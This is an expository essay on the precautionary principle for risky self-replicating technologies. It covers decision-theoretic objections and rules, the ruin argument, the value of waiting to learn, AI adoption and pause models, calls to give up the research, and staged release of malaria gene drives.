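Suppose biologists could build a bacterium that spread by itself through poor farmland and fertilised it. Nobody can yet rule out that it would go on to damage plants everywhere, so the Seas at Risk wording forbids the project. But a ban could also lead to serious harm, because a less careful group might release such a bacterium anyway, and if nobody else had studied it, nobody would know how to stop it. Nobody can rule that out either, so the same wording also forbids the ban, and the government may neither permit the project nor forbid it.

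Manson and Cass Sunstein both made this objection, but Clarke notes that they set it up differently. Manson argues that a precaution may itself cause a catastrophe. His example is the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, where deep cuts in emissions might conceivably bring on a global depression, chaos and the end of American democracy. Sunstein argues that a precaution can do harm just by withholding a benefit. For example, a regulator who insists on long trials of a new drug may let people die whom the drug would have saved. Sunstein's objection applies to a rule like Wingspread, which any harm to human health can trigger. A rule that applies only to worldwide catastrophes mostly avoids his objection but is still open to Manson's.

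Raising the knowledge condition far enough would exclude stories that sound far-fetched, like the Kyoto one. But Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that this helps only if the harm from the precaution does not also meet the higher standard. In the soil bacterium case, that harm might meet it, since a careless rival is at least as plausible as a bacterium that damages plants everywhere.

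Another reply, from John Weckert and James Moor's paper on nanotechnology, is that the duty not to cause harm generally outweighs the duty to do good. So if acting could cause a disaster and not acting could mean missing a benefit, a government should not act. Clarke objects that this ranking has exceptions. If a well-meaning bystander is about to set off a bomb by accident, it seems right to knock him out with a rock, because that saves many lives. Steel adds that passing a regulation is itself an act, so the government causes any harm the regulation does. On that view, the duty not to cause harm counts against the regulation as well as for it.

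People who favour strong versions seldom notice the contradiction, and Clarke thinks this is because they apply the rule to one proposal at a time. They ask whether the bacterium might be dangerous, but not whether the ban might be. Per Sandin, who is more hopeful about the principle, compares it to a hiker's refusal to drink from a mountain stream in case there is a dead reindeer further up. Clarke answers that the hiker is also keeping track of his thirst, perhaps unconsciously, and would drink if he were in danger of collapsing. That is closer to weighing harms and benefits than to a strong precautionary principle.

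Weak versions of the principle avoid the contradiction because they forbid nothing. Critics say they are trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, but regulators have done roughly that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, where the lack of proof that it caused lung disease was used as a reason to disregard the danger until it was too late to prevent severe damage. The Rio version rules out that excuse, but it doesn't help a government that already accepts that the soil bacterium might be dangerous and must decide whether to ban it.

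### Peterson's theorems

The philosopher Martin Peterson tried to show that the principle is flawed even if bans have no dangers of their own. *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006) proves two theorems according to which the principle, used as a rule for choosing between options, conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. The theorems concern any rule that gives special treatment to "fatal" outcomes, meaning those bad enough to trigger the principle.

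One theorem concerns the rule that we should choose whichever act is less likely to end fatally, and be indifferent between two acts that are equally likely to. Suppose two soil bacteria carry the same small chance of disaster, but one is more likely to fertilise the soil. Under this rule, they are equally good. Almost everyone would also accept that, other things being equal, an option is better if a bad outcome is less likely and a good one more likely. By that standard the more useful bacterium is better, which contradicts the rule. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) shows that the conflict remains even when people cannot compare every pair of likelihoods or values. This answers critics who had hoped that the principle was safe under severe uncertainty. The result is a weaker objection to precaution than it may seem, because a cautious person can use benefits to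 break ties. Stewart grants that defenders may reject the indifference clause for that reason.

The other theorem is about a less strict rule, which applies only if one act is *sufficiently* more likely to end fatally. Stefánsson (2018) proves a stronger version of the theorem in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. An invented case shows how the conflict arises. Six designs for a self-copying machine, A to F, carry disaster risks of 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.4%, 1.6%, 1.8% and 2.0%, and each is more useful than the one before. The regulator ignores differences in risk of less than one percentage point. Neighbouring designs differ by only 0.2 points, so the regulator prefers B to A, C to B, and so on up to F. These preferences together imply that F is better than A, but the rule ranks A above F because F is a full point riskier, so the regulator's preferences are circular.

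The regulator could instead ignore any risk of disaster below a fixed level. Stefánsson shows that this avoids the circle, but the regulator then has to assess all policies together rather than one at a time.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of Peterson's proof but challenges its assumptions. The proof presupposes a list of possible outcomes, and precaution may matter most where there is no such list. For example, nobody foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone. Stewart doubts that the principle has any interesting use without at least a provisional description of what might go wrong. That seems right for catastrophe stories, since the story itself provides such a description.

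Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's rule compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcome. Suppose, to put numbers on his example, that one plan for repairing a leaking nuclear plant would kill the crew in one scenario, which has a probability of 10%. A second plan would kill them in any of eight other scenarios, each with a probability of 4%. Peterson's rule compares 10% with 4% and favours the second plan, even though its total risk of killing the crew is 32% and no advocate of precaution would recommend it.

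The most important assumption is Peterson's claim that a loss of ordinary benefits can always be balanced by some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem replies that this naturally conflicts with precaution, which holds that some outcomes are too bad to trade against ordinary benefits. *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2017) defends the original conclusion. Stefánsson takes a middle position, that defenders of the principle may treat the theorems as a list of conditions, at least one of which they must reject. If they reject all trade-offs, they must give up any benefit, however large, to avoid any increase in the risk of disaster, however small, but if they allow some, sharp cut-offs like the regulator's one percentage point will give them circular preferences.

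### Choosing by the worst case

One way to make a strong version precise is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Because the rule compares options, it cannot forbid all of them. It also requires no probabilities. But it leads to absurdly cautious choices in ordinary life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the plane might crash, someone following maximin would take the dull job.

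Stephen Gardiner, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions. The foraging machine comes close to meeting all four, but the soil bacterium does not.

| Gardiner's condition | Foraging machine | Soil bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Holds | Holds, at least before any tests |
| People care little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Holds, if factories that cannot forage supply most of the same goods | Fails, if the bacterium would prevent hunger |
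| The other options could end unacceptably | Holds | Holds |
| The feared outcomes are realistic | Arguable, since bacteria already live off organic matter but nobody has designed such a machine | Depends on whether somebody can say how it would harm plants |

Clarke thinks the second condition rules out most cases in which people appeal to precaution. Opponents of genetically modified crops, for example, argue that the crops won't feed the world or that other methods would, not that feeding the world matters little. On the fourth condition, Jeroen Hopster observes that writers on the subject all seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic threat, not a far-fetched one, but Gardiner admits to having no principled way to tell them apart.

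Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. When a cheap precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends it, so their agreement doesn't help people choose a rule for harder cases. The requirement of certainty also matters for replicators, because a national ban on foraging machines guarantees nothing if a laboratory abroad can build one. The worst outcome is then the same with or without the ban, so maximin does not favor the ban, even if it would make the disaster much less likely.

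Other writers would keep the comparison but measure regret, the gap between what people got and the best they could have got in the circumstances. They would choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In Hansson's example, a lake is dying for unknown reasons. Adding an iron compound might save it, but would do some harm (−5) to animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12.

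| | The iron would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake would die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the iron is −17. But someone who adds the iron can regret at most 5 points, while someone who does nothing can regret 7, so the regret rule recommends adding it. Hansson considers maximin the precautionary choice, because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Supporters of the regret rule prefer it because it gives some weight to lost benefits. A law that only tells an agency to be cautious doesn't settle which view is right. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no rule, including Gardiner's, captures what cautious practices have in common.

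### Fitting the remedy to the threat

Steel accepts that different problems call for different damage conditions, knowledge conditions and remedies, but limits how people may combine them. They should not use any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. The version they choose must also be proportional, which means consistent and efficient. To be consistent, it must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. To be efficient, it must favour the less costly of two precautions that would both work.

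A precautionary rule can answer Manson's objection if it is consistent, meaning that it does not recommend against the same precaution it calls for. Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, so the rule recommends cutting emissions. An effective carbon tax would reduce the world's output in 2050 by an estimated 1 to 3.5%. Steel argues that this loss would not be a catastrophe, so the rule does not recommend against the tax.

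A ban on all research related to the foraging machine might fail the test. Freitas's net against grey dust would have worked only if people had built it in advance, so a ban that stopped work on defences could plausibly lead to catastrophe too. A narrower ban, on building a complete machine that feeds itself, would probably pass. Efficiency might then favour an even less restrictive rule for other self-copying machines. If a design that waits for outside instructions is as safe as having no such machines, regulators should require that design instead of banning them all.

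The soil bacterium is a harder case. If hunger on the scale it might prevent is also a catastrophe, both a permanent ban and immediate release fail the consistency test. Regulators would have to look for a third remedy, such as trials with a weakened strain that cannot survive without an artificial nutrient, and they might not find one that passes.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson raises two further problems with Steel's book, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Steel never defines "catastrophe", and it is unclear how to compare an economic catastrophe with a medical one, although the consistency test depends on this. Steel also wants caution to influence how scientists judge evidence. If regulators then apply a cautious rule to the scientists' report, they may count the same possible harm twice. Scientists could fairly easily remedy this second problem by stating how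 cautious they have been. The first is more serious, because two officials who disagree about what counts as a catastrophe can both apply Steel's method correctly and reach opposite results.

Sunstein attacked strong versions of the precautionary principle but proposed his own for catastrophic harm. Under his version, regulators should take special measures when the worst case is catastrophic and they cannot reliably say how probable it is. They must still consider what those measures would cost and whether they would create catastrophic risks themselves. He does not require proof of harm. *Precautions & nature* allows that controls on a carcinogen might be justified before anyone has established that low exposures cause harm. Under Sunstein's principle, it is easy to give up the foraging machine because people would lose little. For the soil bacterium, regulators would have to compare two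 possible disasters. The principle avoids contradiction by leaving that comparison to their judgement.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a more exact way to be cautious without ignoring costs. Take again the technology with a 99% chance of a gain of 10 and a 1% chance of a loss of 500. One can calculate its value by starting from the worst outcome and adding the improvement of 510 that success would bring, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected value the weight is the probability of success, 0.99. A cautious person gives success a smaller weight, for example 0.99²:

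Expected value: −500 + 0.99 × 510 = 4.9  
Cautious value: −500 + 0.99² × 510 ≈ −0.15

The cautious person narrowly decides against using the technology. If the gain were 20 instead of 10, the cautious value would be about 9.7 and they would go ahead. Because the weight changes smoothly, there are no cut-offs that could create circular preferences. Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how cautious they are, but that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. That would apply to anyone whose replicator might affect future generations.

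The method needs probabilities, which is a limitation when nobody has reliable ones. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) nevertheless argues that extra concern for bad outcomes is a better foundation for precaution than dislike of unknown probabilities.

### The ruin argument

Buchak lets a large enough benefit outweigh a risk of disaster. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three colleagues argue that no benefit can outweigh a risk of ruin. They would reserve the restrictive rule for threats that could spread worldwide and become irreversible.

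To identify such threats, they ask whether harm stays local and whether a single event can dominate the total. One person hardly affects the combined weight of a crowd but can own more than the poorest two billion people together, so statisticians say that weight has thin tails and wealth has fat tails. Road deaths are thin-tailed, so the ban on ruinous risks is no reason to stay at home. Taleb and his co-authors leave a few nuclear power stations to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the damage, though it could be terrible, would be local. Their principle applies to harm that is both fat-tailed and able to spread through the whole system.

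For such harm, they rely on a theorem about repeated risks. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, independently of the others, the probability of ruin at some point in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in 10,000, a single exposure may look acceptable, but 10,000 of them give

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and 46,000 give 99%. If it was reasonable to accept the risk once, it seems just as reasonable to accept it again, and anyone who keeps accepting it is eventually ruined. The paper concludes that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

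This is a good argument against approving risks one at a time. It shows less than the conclusion requires, however, because eventual ruin is certain only if the risks of all the exposures add up without limit. They do if p stays the same for ever. If people learn from each exposure and halve the risk every time, starting from one in 10,000, the total can never exceed

1/10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2/10,000

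or 0.02%, however long they continue. If the risk falls more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of its first value and so on, ruin is still certain in the end, but after a million exposures its probability is only about 0.14%. People can also stop. A hundred exposures at one in 10,000 carry a total risk of 1%, which is a lot for the end of the world but is a long way from inevitable.

The theorem also cannot show that p is above zero. LSE's *Risky Business* defends the ruin argument with the example of a man who will die if he jumps off a two-storey building often enough. The example is convincing because everyone knows that such a fall sometimes kills, but p can also be zero, as it turned out to be for a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere.

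Taleb and his co-authors have a second argument, which does not depend on repetition. Ruin lasts for ever, so they count its cost as infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite cost, gives an infinite expected loss, and no finite benefit can make up for it. The difficulty appears as soon as both options carry some chance of ruin. Suppose that allowing a replicator would bring a one in ten chance of ruin, and that banning it would leave a one in a million chance, because somebody might build it in secret:

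Allow it: 0.1 × ∞ = ∞  
Ban it: 0.000001 × ∞ = ∞

The ban is obviously better, but the calculation rates the options as equal. One can fix this by dropping the infinite loss and choosing whichever option has the lower probability of ruin, using benefits only to break ties. People would then need to estimate the probabilities of ruin, which the paper's approach was meant to avoid. They would also have to give up any amount of ordinary welfare for the slightest reduction in the risk.

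When nobody can estimate those probabilities, the paper's default is that withdrawing a dangerous activity is usually safer than adding a new intervention against it, because interventions in complex systems have unforeseen effects. For grey goo, this means not building foraging machines, rather than building other machines to hunt them. This default lets people choose between a ban and a technological defence without contradiction. It is less useful against dangers that nobody can remove by stopping an activity, such as an asteroid or a replicator that somebody has already released.

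### The dispute over modified crops

Taleb and his co-authors apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which they would severely restrict. The plants can cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the modified genes from the rest. People eat these crops almost everywhere, and in 2014 nearly 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans were modified. Traditional breeders changed crops gradually and in one place at a time, so a bad variety died out locally. Engineers can move a gene between distant species, and farmers may then plant the modified crop across whole continents within a few years. Taleb and his co-authors dismiss the argument that modified crops could prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

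Biologists objected that the paper never explains how the ruin would happen. The Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, understands the fear to be that modified genes make one crop so attractive that the whole world plants it, and a new disease then destroys it. No known process moves genes between crops on the scale this would require. No plant species grows everywhere, since each variety has to suit the local temperature, soil and day length, and few if any plant diseases occur everywhere. The group adds that if such a crop were possible, conventional breeders could produce it too.

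Trevor Charles, another biologist, asked for examples of mechanisms and for evidence that modified organisms spread uncontrollably. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues answer that their argument is about probability and does not need biological citations, just as nobody has to understand carpentry to calculate the odds at roulette. For mechanisms, they point to other connected systems: panic spreads between banks, overloads spread through power grids, and infections pass from person to person. Trade and travel now connect distant ecosystems in a similar way. They also cite a global survey of modified plants that have escaped from cultivation.

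The comparison with roulette weakens the argument it is meant to support. A gambler can calculate the odds without knowing any carpentry only because the number of pockets, and the fact that one of them loses, are already known. With modified crops, people disagree about whether ruin is possible at all, and that is a biological question. In each of the other examples, people also know how one failure causes the next. A gene's escape from a field is evidence of spread, but to cause ruin the gene would also have to keep multiplying in very different environments and do severe damage there.

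Their distinction between breeding and engineering is also less clear than the paper suggests. In their reply to Charles, they cite a 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that ranked methods of changing plants by how likely they were to have unintended effects. Three of the four riskiest were forms of genetic engineering, but the riskiest was mutation breeding, in which breeders expose plants to chemicals or radiation and select from the results. Taleb and colleagues question whether the ranking would hold for effects on whole ecosystems, but they accept that enough mutation would also be concerning. If mutation breeding can raise the same concern, the method of modification matters less than what the new plant can do.

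The biologists' objection that they know of no mechanism is also limited. It is strong evidence about closely studied crops but weaker evidence about organisms that nobody has made yet. It also doesn't help against a replicator designed to spread. The soil bacterium would have to survive outside cultivation to be useful, and a foraging machine could by definition feed itself in the wild. Both designs include a mechanism of spread, so the open questions are how far they would spread and how much harm they would do.

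## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

A government that can neither safely release the soil bacterium nor safely ban it for good could wait while biologists find out how far it would spread. Waiting postpones any benefits. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much people can expect to learn and whether they would still be free to act on what they learn.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a stretch of wilderness that somebody wants to develop. The owner can preserve it this year and still develop it next year, but cannot restore it once it is developed. If people will know more next year about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it now has an advantage that is missed by comparing only developing it now with preserving it for ever. This advantage is the option value of the reversible choice, meaning what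 it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion independently the same year. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If any one is missing, the option value is zero.

### A two-year study

Suppose a technology would yield 10 a year for 20 years. It has probability p of being dangerous, in which case using it would cause a loss of 10,000. A two-year study would settle whether it is dangerous.

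Adopt now: 200 − 10,000p  
Wait for the study: 180 × (1 − p)

Someone who waits gives up two years of benefits but adopts the technology only if it is safe. The two options are worth the same when 9,820p = 20, so waiting is better once p exceeds about 0.2%. An official who compared adopting now only with rejecting the technology for good, which is worth 0, would adopt it whenever p is below 2%. If p is between 0.2% and 2%, that official would adopt the technology immediately when it would be better to wait for a study.

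| Choice, if the technology has a 1% chance of being dangerous | Value |
|---|---|
| Reject it for good | 0 |
| Adopt it now | 100 |
| Wait two years, learn nothing, then adopt it | 80 |
| Wait two years for a study that is always right | 178 |
| Wait two years for a study that misses a fifth of dangerous cases | 159 |
| Wait ten years for a study that is always right | 99 |

Waiting without learning is worse than adopting at once. The 98-point gain, from 80 to 178, comes from the study.

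Real studies make mistakes. If this one misses a fifth of dangerous cases, waiting is worth

0.99 × 180 + 0.01 × 0.2 × (180 − 10,000) ≈ 159

Waiting for the study is better than adopting now even if the study misses nearly 80% of dangerous cases. But once the technology has passed the weaker study, a second study of the same quality isn't worth waiting for. The chance that the technology is dangerous is then about 0.2%, and adopting it is worth about 160, compared with about 156 for waiting.

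All of this assumes the study is safe, but a study that required building the replicator might itself cause the disaster. If it did so in half the cases where the technology was dangerous, waiting for a perfect study would be worth 128 instead of 178. This is a serious problem for mirror bacteria, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules, because the most informative experiments would require making them.

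### When expected learning favours less caution

People can use many dangerous things in larger or smaller amounts, whereas a wilderness is either developed or not. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose use may cause damage later, and asked whether people should use less of it now if they expect scientists to learn more about the damage.

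Expected learning has two opposite effects here. People who will know more can cut back later if the news is bad, which is a reason to use the good more freely today. But how much they can use later now depends on the news, and cautious people keep something in reserve when their future is uncertain. Gollier and his colleagues found that expected learning justifies more caution now only if the second effect is strong enough. If u is the utility that people get from consumption, the condition is

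−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′)

The left side is what economists call prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty makes a person hold something in reserve. The right side is twice the person's risk aversion. In a commonly used family of utility functions, risk aversion at consumption c is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Many economists think γ is above 1. For people with γ above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to use more of the good today, even though they dislike risk more than people with a lower γ.

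This result holds only if lighter use later can make up for heavy use now. It could apply to machines that copy themselves only while a transmitter sends them instructions, since their owners can switch them off, but not to a free-living replicator. Releasing fewer of those next year doesn't stop the ones already multiplying. Arrow and Fisher's argument is the better guide for an irreversible release.

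### How fast to adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With some probability the new technology will lead to a disaster, which arrives at random. Every sector using the technology then suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman have generative AI in mind, and give the example of schools that may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it is clear that they harm learning. A sector should switch when

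gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × all later losses

As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology is disastrous and that, if it is, the disaster arrives at an average rate of 5% a year. After 20 quiet years, the chance that a disaster is still to come has fallen to about 4%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up adoption only when people are fairly sure it is safe.

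If the possible damage is large, then after an initial period, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. It would do more harm in a disaster, while a short delay takes away little of its benefit because most of that benefit lies far in the future.

Firms adopt too fast in the model because they bear only part of the damage. In the case of the two-year study, with p = 1%, a firm that would bear only a tenth of the loss values adopting now at 200 − 10 = 190 and waiting at about 178, so it adopts now. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct the firms' incentives. Where regulators can't set such taxes, they could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

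The model fits replicators less well than it fits chatbots. It assumes that damage stays within the sectors that use the technology, but a replicator that escapes from one farm can reach all the others. It also assumes, for simplicity, that people learn equally fast however little they use the technology. And if a replicator spreads slowly, years without visible damage are weaker evidence of safety than the model's formula implies.

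Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people care only about expected output. They contrast this with a 2023 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. In Jones's model, whether to use AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person's future is worth 4 at today's income and 0 if everyone dies. If ten times the income would raise that value to 6.3, and further growth would keep raising it, the person might accept up to a 37% chance of extinction in exchange. If no income could raise it above 5, the person should refuse any risk over 20%, even for unlimited wealth. Both figures are alarmingly high, partly because the example leaves out everyone not yet born.

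In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn both by advancing the technology, which is risky because they cannot undo an advance, and by letting time pass, which means going without benefits in the meantime. Going slowly now keeps open the option of stopping later. The paper defends speed limits on firms that impose risks on other people. But it also judges, with hindsight, that a 2023 open letter was premature in demanding that developers build powerful AI only once they were confident it would be safe. People had since learned a great deal from more capable systems, which had not caused significant harm. That is some evidence that the risk was low, although taking a risk can be a mistake even when it turns out well.

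*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early with pausing late. Safety knowledge from an early pause protects more of the development that follows, but it may go out of date. If the knowledge loses half its value with each unit of progress in capability, only an eighth of that value is left after three units. More capable systems may also make safety research more productive, which is another reason to pause later, but a late pause leaves the earlier stages unprotected. The comparison assumes that development continues along the same path after either pause. Outdated safety knowledge would be a particular problem with self-evolving replicators.

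### What waiting costs

In the example, waiting two years lost 20 points, but a real delay may lead to deaths. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. If a new way of controlling mosquitoes were ready to use and could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it for a two-year study would lead to about 122,000 more deaths. The study would be worth the delay only if it averted a larger expected loss.

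People may also learn nothing by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can learn only by developing the land, it may be worth developing a small part to see what happens. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case for companies that are considering AI. A pilot costs less than full deployment, and the company can learn things about its own work that it wouldn't learn by waiting, while remaining free to give up.

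The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that a trial preserves a real option only if its possible losses are limited and it leaves a meaningful decision to make afterwards. A company can cancel a disappointing software pilot, but it may be impossible to stop an organism that spreads by itself after releasing it in a trial.

Rivals who refuse to wait can remove most of the value of waiting. Suppose the study is always right and p is 1%, as before, but a second laboratory may release the technology anyway. If it certainly will, waiting no longer prevents the disaster and is worth only 78 to the first laboratory, less than the 100 from going ahead. The first laboratory should still wait unless it thinks the other is more than about 78% likely to go ahead. But if each laboratory is convinced that the other won't wait, both will go ahead, even though both would be better off if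 both waited.

That result assumes each laboratory counts the whole loss. If each counts only its own share, as firms do in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, even a promise from the other laboratory may not be enough. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are also unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, or when pollution is global. An agreement with inspections could help by giving each laboratory reason to believe the other is waiting.

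### Giving up the research

Bill Joy's 2000 essay called for relinquishment, which goes further than waiting. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Joy feared that self-replicating technologies would require little more than knowledge, so that small groups or even individuals could cause mass destruction. If that is right, controlling the finished machines would come too late, and people would have to stop pursuing some of the knowledge. Joy was encouraged by the example of biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 and an international convention banned in 1972.

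Freitas and Merkle argue that relinquishing the research would make the world more dangerous. They expect that attempts to block it would fail, and would mainly slow down the responsible groups that would otherwise work on defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who recalls that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that German missiles later bombarded London "rather than the other way around". Nearly 70 years separate the law from the missiles, so the story is weak evidence of the law's effect.

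Freitas and Merkle's argument depends on whom a ban would delay most. Suppose that without a ban, an attacker could build a foraging replicator in 20 years and defences would be ready in 25, leaving a dangerous gap of five years. A ban that delayed the attacker by three years and the defences by ten would widen the gap to 12 years. If it delayed the attacker by 15 years and the defences by ten, the gap would disappear. Freitas and Merkle give reasons to expect a wider gap, since criminals and secret military programmes would ignore the law. But attackers often rely on what responsible scientists publish, so they might be delayed too if those scientists stopped publishing.

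Joy also doubted that the defences would be safe. Replying to Freitas, he called a global shield of protective nanomachines "outlandishly dangerous" and could not imagine anyone deploying it. This worry is reasonable for defences that are themselves replicators, but it doesn't apply to the infrared satellites that Freitas also proposed. By 2003 Joy said people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start", which Freitas and Merkle took as an admission that they were right.

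The two sides were closer than the word "relinquishment" suggests. Freitas's moratorium would have banned building foraging replicators but allowed simulating them on computers. The two sides still disagreed about whether to restrict the knowledge as well as the machines. The history of biological weapons gives each side some support. Most countries kept to the 1972 convention, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme.

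Freitas and Merkle would regulate molecular machines the way governments regulate explosives. Anyone may buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals may use stronger charges, and treaties restrict nuclear weapons to a few states. Freitas and Merkle admit that criminals will sometimes get round the rules. Society can tolerate this with fireworks because an illegal rocket injures only the people nearby. But one breach involving a free-living replicator might cause a catastrophe, so the rules would have to prevent violations far more reliably.

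### Gene drives and staged release

A middle course between waiting and full commitment is to release a technology in stages, starting with versions that die out on their own. Biologists did something similar in the 1970s when they confined recombinant DNA to bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Malaria researchers are now deciding how to release gene drives in stages.

An animal usually passes a gene variant it inherited from one parent to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises this to nearly all of them, as NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* explains. In the usual design, the drive carries instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts the matching chromosome at the place where the drive would sit. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the chromosome that has the drive, so an animal that inherited one copy now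 has two in the cells that make its eggs or sperm. The drive is therefore itself a replicator, because it copies itself from one chromosome to another.

Let q be the share of chromosomes in the population that carry the drive. If mating is random, the copying never fails and the drive does its carriers no harm, an animal passes on a chromosome without the drive only if both of its own copies lack it. In the next generation the share is

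q′ = 1 − (1 − q)²

If the drive starts on one chromosome in a thousand, it reaches 64% of chromosomes after 10 generations and 98% after 12. Starting from one in a million adds only about 10 generations.

This is why a standard drive may not stop at a border. Even a few carriers that cross it could start the same process on the other side, though they might die before breeding. Moloo notes in *Cutting Corners on Consent* that mosquitoes can travel hundreds of miles on winds 40 to 290 metres above the ground. She concludes that researchers would need consent from people far beyond the villages where they release the insects.

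A drive spreads only through mating, so it could pass to closely related species that interbreed with its carriers, but it can't move from mosquitoes to crops or people. The worst plausible outcome is the loss of a few mosquito species and whatever depends on them. Federica Bernardini, who works on the drives at Imperial College London, says environmental studies suggest that these mosquitoes are not essential to any food chain. Ecologists could still be wrong about some local effect, and the mosquitoes would be hard to bring back after a standard drive had spread.

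Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College and the University of Oxford, is developing a gene drive that makes female mosquitoes sterile if they inherit it from both parents. At first most carriers have only one copy and can breed, so the drive spreads. As it becomes common, more females are sterile and the population collapses. The drive controlled mosquito populations over a year in large cages that imitated natural conditions. In December 2025 the researchers reported a version that also makes most of the offspring male. It eliminated caged populations without producing resistant mosquitoes, but resistance has far fewer chances to arise in a cage than across a continent, where there are far more mosquitoes.

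Self-limiting gene drives would spread for a while and then stop. In a "daisy chain", engineers split the drive into pieces, such as A, B and C. C makes cells copy B, and B makes them copy A, but nothing copies C. If C slightly burdens its carriers and becomes 10% rarer every generation, only about 12% of its original share remains after 20 generations. B then stops spreading, and A stops after it. A threshold drive spreads only where its carriers already make up a certain share of the population, perhaps 30%. If a few modified mosquitoes blew across a border, they would stay below the threshold and their drive would die out. People could reverse a release by adding enough unmodified mosquitoes to bring the carriers' share back below the threshold.

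These designs keep an option open that a standard drive would close, but they need larger or repeated releases, which would be expensive across rural Africa. A daisy chain could also fail to stop if a chance rearrangement joined its pieces so that each caused another to be copied. A successful trial would show what happens when mosquitoes disappear from one area, but it would provide much less evidence about what a standard drive would do over decades and across several countries.

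Gene-drive research is still at an early stage. Researchers test a drive in small cages, then in larger indoor enclosures, and use mathematical models to predict how it would spread, according to NewsGhana's *Inside the science*. UA.News reported that as of November 2026, nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. Scientists in Uganda are studying modified mosquitoes, kept in containment, that produce mostly male offspring but carry no gene drive.

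African opinion on gene drives is divided. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that researchers at a conference in Arusha saw gene drives as a promising way to help eliminate malaria from Tanzania. Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition there that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium because fewer mosquitoes could have unpredictable effects on the environment. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence and make the final decision themselves. He also asks who would pay for any harm and whether anyone could stop a release once it had begun, which may not be possible with a standard drive.

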